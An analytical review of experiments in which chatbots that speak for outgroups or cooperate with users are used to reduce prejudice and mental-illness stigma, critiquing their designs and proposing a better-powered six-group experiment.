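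Students cooperating with GroupEnvoy sometimes left the work to it. One said, "I left the task of summarizing our opinions to the AI." Three of the nine assumed that the chatbot would represent the Chinese students' perspective and did not try to imagine it themselves. Some document readers, by contrast, ran short of time and skipped the personal introductions.

In the interviews, chatbot users mostly described feeling less reluctant to meet Chinese students, while half of those who read a document described wanting to meet them more. Hata and colleagues infer that a chatbot lowers anxiety and a document builds motivation. But ratings of the intention to have contact rose by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.71 and 0.70 points), so they don't support the idea that a document builds motivation more than a chatbot does.

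### Talking with a chatbot from the other party

The evidence on political groups comes from much larger samples. Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. They call a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other side "synthetic contact".

The clearest test had 679 Democrats. Some spent ten minutes with a chatbot that played a Republican. Acting as neutral policy researchers, they interviewed it about environmental policy. Others debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, and the rest played the video game *Space Invaders*. Everyone then rated their warmth toward Republicans on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. The averages were 29.2 after the Republican chatbot, 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game. The Republican chatbot's advantage was d = 0.58 over the pet debate and d = 0.59 over the game.

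Chatting with an AI about pets therefore raised warmth toward Republicans no more than playing the alien-shooting game did, which matches what Argyle and colleagues found with chats about board games. The difference must have come from what the Republican chatbot said or from its speaking as a Republican. If conversation takes the place of joint work in the four-cell table, the contact group is A, the pet group is C, and the game group is roughly D. There was no group for B, in which people would only have read what Republicans think about the environment, so a page of quotations might have raised warmth just as much.

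The contact group was also smaller than the others, with 198 people against 244 and 237. Lira Luttges and colleagues recruited 753 people and excluded 74 who looked like bots, finished implausibly fast or switched browser tabs more than twice during the task. They do not report how many people each rule removed from each group. People interviewing a Republican about policy may have had more reason to switch tabs to look something up than people playing a game, but that is only a guess.

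Chance could also have contributed. If everyone was equally likely to join each group, numbers this uneven would arise about one time in 15. In a later study the contact group was again smaller, with 524 people against 580, which makes it more likely that more people were excluded from the contact group.

This probably doesn't overturn the result. Suppose 251 people had started in each group, with 53 missing from the contact group. Even if all 53 had rated Republicans at zero, the group's average would have been 23.0, still 6 points above the other two. The later study also measured warmth before the chat. With those ratings adjusted for, a five-minute conversation still raised warmth 9.75 points more than the pet debate did (d = 0.46).

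Most of that gain was gone a week later, when the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points (confidence interval −0.41 to 2.47). A rank-based analysis, which is better suited to the many ratings near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. Averaging the one-week results of both studies also gave a small positive effect (d = 0.12), but this analysis was exploratory and did not adjust for people's initial warmth.

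### Information or friendliness

Research on contact between people attributes its effects more to anxiety and empathy than to knowledge. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that synthetic contact, in which people talk with a chatbot that speaks for another social group, instead works mainly by telling people things that contradict their stereotypes. To test this, they had a language model rate 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

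Party and pet chatbots differed most in how far they contradicted stereotypes of a group, averaging 2.83 and 1.33 respectively. But the scoring rules gave a 1 to any conversation in which the chatbot represented no social group, so pet chatbots were bound to score low. They scored slightly higher than party chatbots on the other measure of information, how specific the chatbot was.

Comparing the chatbots' friendliness is more informative, because both could have scored high on it. In the three-group experiment, the Republican chatbot was about as friendly as the pet chatbot and slightly less empathic, yet it raised warmth by 12 points. This is good evidence that a large immediate effect doesn't require an especially kind chatbot.

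The two later experiments are harder to interpret because either the information or the chatbot's manner could have caused the gain in warmth. Lira Luttges and colleagues write that the chatbots differed only in topic, but the chatbots' instructions also differed in tone. The party chatbot had to be warm and self-deprecating, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and admit where its own side was wrong, while the pet chatbot had to look for points to dispute.

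In another study, 500 Democrats and Republicans each talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that spoke for the other party. Both groups ended up with more accurate beliefs about the other's environmental attitudes, and warmth toward the other side rose by 4.3 points. Democrats whose beliefs improved more also warmed more (r = 0.22), so correcting false beliefs may explain part of their gain. Republicans also warmed, but how much they warmed was unrelated to how much their beliefs improved (r = −0.01), so something else must have caused it. Because the study had no comparison group, the cause could even have been a wish to give a kinder answer the second time.

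### Refugees, immigrants and transgender people

One set of experiments on refugees did include people who only read information. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) studied 1,358 people in the United Kingdom and Kenya. Some discussed their concerns with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions. Others had a chat focused on refugees' feelings or were interviewed about their own values. In a role-play, participants imagined leaving home or reaching a border and described what they thought and felt. The comparison groups talked about cats and dogs or read a flyer of facts about refugees.

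The role-play worked best. In the first British experiment, it raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 compared with the pet chat and by 7.5 points compared with the flyer. In Kenya, the differences were 12.6 and 8.4 points.

The chatbot that supplied facts is the fairest comparison with the flyer, and it had no clear advantage. In Kenya it did 2.7 points better than the flyer, a difference far from statistically significant. In Britain it did 1.1 points better than the pet chat, while the figures for the role-play imply that the flyer did about 2.2 points better than the pet chat (9.7 − 7.5). Presenting the facts in conversation seems to have added little to presenting them on paper.

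The role-play had twelve rounds of messages, twice as many as the other chats about refugees, and no participants read a refugee's story without taking part in it. So the experiments don't show whether participation or the story was responsible for its effect. The role-play also reversed the usual arrangement. The participant spoke as the refugee and the chatbot set the scene, which is closer to writing a story with an AI than to meeting a member of an outgroup.

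Bashardoust and colleagues found no significant change in general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem, and describe these perceptions as stable. "Stable" is slightly too strong for the first experiment, where the role-play improved perceptions by an estimated 3.9 points and the chat about feelings by 4.1, though these estimates were less precise than those for support. The second British experiment showed no sign of improvement, either immediately or two weeks later. People may become more willing to help a group without thinking better of its members.

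In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 White Americans talked with GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants or about technology. In the conversations about immigrants, the chatbot presented them as fellow Americans, as both American and Latin American, or as a separate group, but did not pose as an immigrant itself. Both inclusive versions made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and people who got these versions were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But no version had a significant direct effect on actual behaviour or on beliefs about diversity. Because every participant used the chatbot, a written text might have changed how people saw immigrants just as much.

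In work on transgender people, the chatbot has mostly acted as a skilled campaigner. *Can AI help reduce prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for conversations about transgender rights that appealed to each person's moral values. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated a method in which canvassers hold long, personal conversations with voters. Both projects aim to make an effective but expensive kind of human conversation cheaper.

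An AI can also bring members of different groups together. Hata and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan by Sahab and others, in which an AI guided online discussions between members of different ethnic groups and reduced anxiety and prejudice. With this approach, the AI doesn't have to speak for anyone, but the participants need a common language and must be willing to meet.

### From the chatbot to real people

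The thermometers in these studies measured feelings toward Republicans or Democrats, not toward the chatbot, so people felt somewhat warmer toward the group itself, at least for a few minutes. Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether behaviour changed. In their study, 1,069 people chatted for five minutes with either a chatbot from the other party, which talked about immigration, or the pet chatbot. People then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes, and they had to do whichever they chose.

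After talking to the party chatbot, 67% of people chose the real conversation, compared with 61% after the pet chatbot (p = 0.025). The difference is small and imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 12 points. People who used the party chatbot had also just practised asking about the other side's views, so they may have felt better prepared without feeling any warmer. Still, the choice is stronger evidence than another rating would be, because it committed people to a real meeting.

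People may also prefer the chatbot to the meeting it is supposed to prepare them for. In a separate study, Lira Luttges and colleagues let people avoid a three-minute political chat by writing about death instead, and varied how long they would have to write. On average, people would write for up to 9.65 minutes to avoid a human opponent and 5.06 minutes to avoid a chatbot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so most of the gap comes from a minority with a very strong aversion to meeting a human opponent. A chatbot might be most useful for that minority, or it might give them a reason never to meet one.

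Desforges and colleagues (1997) found that whether people extend their attitude toward a partner to the partner's group depends partly on whether the partner seems typical of that group. In a related experiment, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. They randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant.

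Warmth toward the other party rose most when people talked to a chatbot that spoke for that party and agreed with them. It rose 4.3 points more than when an agreeing chatbot spoke for their own party. People also placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. They judged chatbots that broke with their party's expected position to be less representative of it, so attitudes toward a group can evidently improve even when its spokesman seems unusual. Neither the gain in warmth nor the change in perceived distance was still significant at least four weeks later.

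Kim and colleagues also report that people who talked with a chatbot from the other party were less willing to discuss politics in future with the group it represented than people whose chatbot came from their own party. The first group was asked about talking to the other party, and the second about talking to their own. Most people would rather talk politics with their own side whichever chatbot they had just used, so the difference doesn't show that the conversation backfired and made people less willing.

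In the GroupEnvoy study, only two of the 17 students said in interviews that they had come to see Chinese people in general differently. Others pointed out that students who choose to study in Japan probably like Japan already. Hata and colleagues conclude that the improvement in attitudes did not extend beyond Chinese students. However, the questionnaire results contradict the interviews. Across all 17 students, attitudes to Chinese people in general rose by 0.57 points, compared with 0.48 for Chinese students. The study had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of either rise came from its material.

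People's attitudes may also change less when they know their partner is an AI. One student said their preconceptions "just softened a little" because the chatbot was "not the actual person."

### When the chatbot gets the group wrong

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how accurate their chatbots were. They gave each one the same six statements about environmental concern that participants had rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

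| Group | Its members' own answers | Chatbot's answers | Other party's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 3.96 |

Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, by d = 0.61 for Republicans and 0.56 for Democrats. The Republican chatbot still helped because Democrats' own picture of Republicans was much less accurate than the chatbot's portrayal.

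The chatbot's answers about Democrats were further from the truth than the average Republican estimate, but individual Republicans still became slightly more accurate. The average estimate was close to the truth partly because some people guessed too high and others too low, while a typical individual was off by about 0.7 points. A chatbot that is off by 0.4 points can improve on a typical individual's guess. But it may also replace errors in both directions with one shared error, so that everybody overestimates how much Democrats care about the environment.

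These figures come from the chatbots' answers to a questionnaire. The chatbots may express milder or more extreme views in conversation, especially when instructed to be fair to the other side.

Simulated people can still be caricatures when they are based on data from real people. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built simulated Americans from individual answers to the American National Election Studies. They gave each one statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and groups it loved or hated. The gap between how the simulated partisans rated their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. Every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same about Democrats.

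When the researchers removed the lists of loves and hates, the thermometer ratings matched the survey, but the insults continued. Removing the party label as well stopped the insults but made the thermometer gap smaller than in the survey, and no version matched real people on every measure.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records someone's position on an issue but not how much they care about it, while a model may treat every statement as something it should always act on. They expect interviews to work better because people talk about what matters to them. GroupEnvoy's discussion transcript is more like an interview than a list of survey answers, which may be one reason the Chinese students recognised their views in it.

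Members of the group may object even to an accurate chatbot. A class at United Nations University created Amina, an AI avatar of a woman who fled Sudan and lives in a camp in Chad. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* quotes the avatar's words to a reporter: "It's tough here in the camp, but we're staying strong." United Nations University reports that workshop participants asked why anyone would need an artificial refugee when millions of real ones can tell their own stories. Some feared that such avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

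A chatbot can also win people over by making a group seem more agreeable than it is, which is the opposite of the extremity in the party chatbots. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a chatbot whose stance the researchers had picked at random led people to estimate the other party's position as closer to their own. Warmth gained that way may not last once people talk to a real member of the party who disagrees with them. Studies that measure only warmth would miss this problem, so they also need to compare what people believe about the group afterwards with what its members think.

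## Why the effects of cooperation and information have not been separated

No experiment has varied both cooperation with a chatbot and the information people receive while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiments lack at least one comparison group or test something simpler than cooperation, such as conversation.

### The groups each experiment had

In the four-cell comparison, people in A work jointly on relevant material and people in B only read it. People in C and D do the same two things with unrelated material. The table counts as "joint work" whatever each experiment had people do beyond reading:

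| Experiment | Form of joint work | Groups | Comparisons it allows | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | Summaries with a chatbot | A, B, C | A − B, A − C | D |
| Costello and colleagues (shootings) | Conversation | A, B, C | A − B, A − C | D |
| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | Conversation | A, B, C | A − B, A − C | D |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Writing a story with AI | A, B, C | A − B, A − C | D |
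| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Autocomplete | A, B, D | A − B, B − D | C |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, three-group experiment | Conversation | A, C, D | A − C, C − D | B |
| Hata and colleagues | Conversation | A, B | A − B | C, D |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Autocomplete | A, D | A − D | B, C |
| Argyle and colleagues | Conversation | A, B, C, D | All, including the interaction | None |
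| Fong and Mak | Choices on a website | A, B, C, D | All, including the interaction | None |

Only the last two experiments had all four groups, and neither gave people a shared task. Fong and Mak's websites also had no chatbot.

Some of the missing groups would test specific explanations. For example, Bhat and colleagues suggest that the persuasive effects of autocomplete may depend on the assistant being opinionated, and a neutral version (C) would test this.

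An experiment with four groups can't separate the two effects if the groups vary something else. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 200 people either read paragraphs from a partner or discussed the same topics with a partner live. The partner was either a human or a bot. This design includes groups A and B twice, once for each kind of partner, but omits C and D.

Combining results across studies doesn't solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight conditions in which a model sent a single message with four in which it held a conversation. Single messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse, with a confidence interval from 0.20 worse to 0.10 better. Twelve conditions are very few, and the studies also differed in topic, model and participants.

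### What changes along with cooperation

People who cooperate with a chatbot usually spend longer on the material than people who read it. In the Holly experiment, the difference was about three minutes a day. *A mechanism-oriented immersive virtual reality intervention for psychological distress and helplessness-related processes* describes a planned trial for older hospital patients that shows how to avoid this problem. Both groups will use the same headset, see the same natural scenes, and have the same number and length of sessions. The control group will sit on a virtual bench with the interactive features turned off. A stigma experiment could match time in the same way, but the readers would need enough text to avoid spending the extra minutes waiting.

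A joint task also makes people pay attention, because it is hard to summarise a passage after only skimming it. A quiz can show whether people who only read the passage learned as much as those who worked with the chatbot. *The Role of User Control* compared two versions of a hepatitis website with identical pages, and also tested people who had not seen the site to check whether visitors had learned its content or just clicked through. A quiz can measure a difference in learning but not remove it. Researchers could remove most of it by asking the readers to write a summary alone. If their attitudes changed as much as those of people who wrote one with the chatbot, the chatbot would not have been necessary for the change.

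The groups may also see different facts. Earlier studies of tutoring had this problem because tutors often covered different content from the text or lecture they were compared with. *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on physics in which all students covered the same content. Dialogue was reliably better than text when students who had not taken college physics studied material written for those who had, but not when the material suited the students' level.

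If the same is true of attitudes, a chatbot would add most when the passage is hard to understand. The Holly experiment gave short passages to university students, so Holly may have had little to clarify. To account for the number of facts, Alavi and colleagues used software to track which ones came up, and a joint task could use the same method.

Holly also told students what their summaries lacked, while the readers got no such feedback. People who summarise alone could get the same corrections from an automatic form that doesn't present itself as a partner.

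Looking only at the cooperating group and checking whether the most active people changed most would not help much. VanLehn and colleagues review several tutoring studies in which students who said more also learned more, but they point out that this correlation does not establish causation. A student who already knows the subject, or cares about it, may have more to say.

Liking for the partner needs different treatment because cooperation may work partly by increasing it. If the joint task makes people like Holly and they therefore think better of people with depression, statistically adjusting for liking would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to find. It is better to use the same character in every group, measure liking separately, and ask about people with depression in general.

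People may also guess what the researchers want. Holly told both groups given passages on mental illness that the aim was to understand people with depression. Students who summarised passages about sleep had less reason to expect questions about stigma, although Holly's story gave them a strong hint. Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by hiding the stigma questions among questions about other groups, in what looks like a separate survey. They can also measure a choice that requires people to give something up. For example, Fong and Mak suggest paying people for completing the questionnaires and letting them donate the money to a mental health charity.

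Repeated questions make guessing easier, since people can remember their earlier answers and deliberately improve on them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) avoided this by splitting a 57-item questionnaire about personal values into three forms of 19 items, so that nobody saw the same item twice. The researchers first gave all the items to 100 other people and found that the forms produced equivalent scores to within half a point on a six-point scale.

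In the main experiment, 200 adults gave advice about three dilemmas. Some discussed the second dilemma with a chatbot, while the rest read a fixed AI response in the same interface. Compared with reading, chatting temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal goals and away from social ones. Everyone wrote advice, so the effort of writing can't explain the difference. But the chats and the fixed response used different words and could raise different points.

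A demanding task may also make people quit. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people left during the dialogue without giving a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. Counting everyone who left as unchanged reduced the dialogue's advantage over the message from about 2.9 points to 2.2. Far more people could drop out of a joint task that lasts two weeks, and those who stay may be the ones who enjoy it.

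### Reading someone else's session

A yoked control would address several of these differences at once. In this design, one person reads the transcript of another's session, as suggested earlier for persuasive chats. With a joint task, the reader would see the same facts, corrections and final summary as the person who worked with the chatbot.

*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* explains the method for a learning game that gives players help when they need it. In each pair, one randomly chosen player gets help that fits their own needs, and the other gets the same help. Any difference in results then comes from how well the help fits, not from its amount.

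For the same reason, a yoked control can't isolate cooperation. Suppose one student tells the chatbot that people with depression are lazy, and it explains why that is wrong. A second student, the control, reads the transcript, but he believes that people with depression are dangerous, not lazy. The transcript addresses the first student's belief but not his.

The transcript may also be harder to follow. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, who rely on that design to understand it. Someone else reading the transcript may not know what a phrase like "the point you made earlier" refers to. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) hold that conversation partners work out meaning together, and their evidence includes a 1989 comparison of partners with overhearers.

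Observers don't always do worse, though. In two studies by Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (*Why students learn more from dialogue*), college students who worked in pairs while watching videos of tutoring could learn as much as the students in the videos. But because these observers worked together, the result may not apply to someone reading a transcript alone.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch by pairing people who start out with similar views. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* compared students who chose the order of their practice problems with students who got an order someone else had chosen, and matched the two groups on their initial test scores. For stigma, it would be better to match people on the main concern they express than on their total score, because two people with the same score may have different reasons for it.

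The single message in *Just the Facts* kept the relevance of a conversation but not its wording. An experiment with both a yoked transcript and a tailored message could show whether relevance or wording matters more.

### Why the comparison also needs a chat without a task

A yoked transcript removes both the exchange and the shared task, so researchers also need the group that discusses the passage without a task. The total advantage of cooperation then splits into two parts:

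cooperation − reading = (cooperation − chat) + (chat − reading).

Suppose social distance falls by 5 points after cooperation, 4.5 after a chat with no shared task, and 3 after reading. Cooperation reduces social distance by 2 points more than reading, but 1.5 of those points come from having a conversation and only 0.5 from the shared task. Without the chat group, the researchers would probably attribute all 2 points to cooperation.

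The chat has to be about the same passage. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group instead talked with a chatbot about travel. Half of the study's twelve policy topics concerned how people interact with AI chatbots, and the researchers thought that just using one might change people's views on those topics. The travel chat controls for that effect, but it can't show whether a shared task adds anything to a relevant conversation.

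### How many people an experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups at the 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect size d is squared, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

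The Holly experiment had about 26 people per group. Rearranging the formula gives d = √(15.7 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.78 as the smallest benefit of cooperation over reading that it could reliably detect, which is close to a large effect. This is twice the average effect of contact in the 27 randomised experiments that Paluck and her co-authors reviewed, and in most of those the comparison group did much less. A benefit of 0.2 is more realistic, and detecting it takes about 390 people per group.

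Testing whether cooperation works better with relevant material takes more. The interaction, A − B − C + D, combines four averages, each with its own random error, which doubles the variance compared with a difference between two groups. The number needed in each group also doubles:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 31.4 ÷ d².

For an interaction of 0.2, this gives about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total. An interaction of 0.2 is quite large. It would occur, for example, if joint work reduced stigma by 0.2 standard deviations with a passage about depression and not at all with one about sleep. If joint work reduced stigma by 0.1 with the passage about sleep, the interaction would be 0.1, and the experiment would need more than 12,000 people.

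Measuring attitudes before the session makes these numbers smaller, because much of the variation in final scores comes from where people started. If the two scores have a correlation of r, analysis of covariance multiplies the required number by 1 − r²:

| Effect to detect (d = 0.2) | No baseline | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between two groups | 390 per group | 295 per group | 200 per group |
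| Interaction across four groups | 785 per group | 590 per group | 400 per group |

Comparing change scores reduces the number of participants needed by less than analysis of covariance does. It multiplies that number by 2(1 − r), which gives no reduction when r is 0.5. When r is 0.7, the reduction is 40%, compared with 49% for analysis of covariance.

Large studies of chatbots can still be too small for this question. The dialogue and single-message groups in *Just the Facts* had 336 and 364 people, enough to detect a difference of about 4.6 points with 80% power. The observed difference was 2.8 points. Detecting a difference of that size with the same power would have required more than 900 people per group.

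### An experiment that could answer the question

An adequate experiment on stigma could have six groups. People would write a summary with a chatbot, chat with it without a task, or read a transcript of someone else writing a summary with it, and the material would be about either depression or sleep. With 400 people per group and a baseline correlation of 0.7, the researchers could detect an interaction of 0.2 between topic and any two of the activities. They would have to recruit about 2,830 people if 15% dropped out.

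The researchers would recruit adults of all ages, not only students, and publish their main comparison and analysis plan in advance. Two weeks before the session, everyone would complete a survey about several social groups, which would include the baseline questions on depression without making them stand out. The researchers would then randomly assign people to groups and pair each reader with someone from the joint-task group who had expressed a similar concern about people with depression. The joint sessions would have to come first, and the writers would have to agree to share their transcripts.

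Every group would get one sentence explaining that the chatbot is an AI playing a student with depression. The sentence would leave out her story, because the story may have caused most of the improvement in the Holly experiment. A brief introduction is also closer to the one students got in the 1991 experiment.

The joint task needs an obvious purpose, which the summaries about sleep in the Holly experiment lacked. The person and the chatbot could write a short handout on depression or sleep that new students will receive. In the chat groups, participants would discuss the same passage with the same chatbot for the same amount of time, but they would not produce anything. Software would check that each session covered the same list of facts.

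Afterwards, everyone would answer questions about the person with depression described in the first survey and about people with depression in general. They would also decide how much of a small bonus to keep and how much to give to a mental health charity. Last, they would take a quiz on the passage, rate the chatbot, say whether they had shared a goal with it and guess the purpose of the study, because asking these questions earlier could affect the attitude ratings.

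The researchers would repeat the attitude questions after one week and after two months, because several effects in earlier experiments had faded by then. They would include everyone assigned to a group in the analysis and test how much the results depend on those who dropped out.

### The case for testing the whole package

This experiment would be expensive. At $15 per person, 2,830 participants would cost about $42,000. A two-week version at Song and colleagues' rate of $85 would cost about $240,000. Chatbots also change quickly. The Holly experiment used GPT-3.5, and a precise estimate of the effect of adding a joint task to that model would be of limited use to someone building a chatbot now.

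A charity or university that wants to reduce stigma might also object that it only has to choose between a chatbot and a leaflet, each as people would really use it. Forcing both to take equal time would make that comparison less realistic. If the chatbot reduces stigma more at an acceptable cost, the organization can use it without knowing why it works better.

That is a good argument for comparing whole packages when choosing between two finished products, but it is weaker when someone wants to change one of them. A joint task takes extra time, so a designer would want to know whether removing it would do harm. A package that works for depression may also need changes before it works for schizophrenia, and a test of the whole package gives little guidance about which parts to keep.

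Researchers could first run a cheaper experiment that compares a complete cooperative chatbot with a well-written text. With a baseline correlation of 0.7, this experiment needs about 200 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2. Allowing for the same dropout, researchers would need to recruit 470 people, at a cost of about $7,000 for a single session. If the chatbot had a clear advantage, the six-group experiment could show which parts of it were responsible. If the chatbot had no advantage, there would be less reason to pay for the larger experiment, unless the researchers suspected that one part increased the effect while another reduced it.
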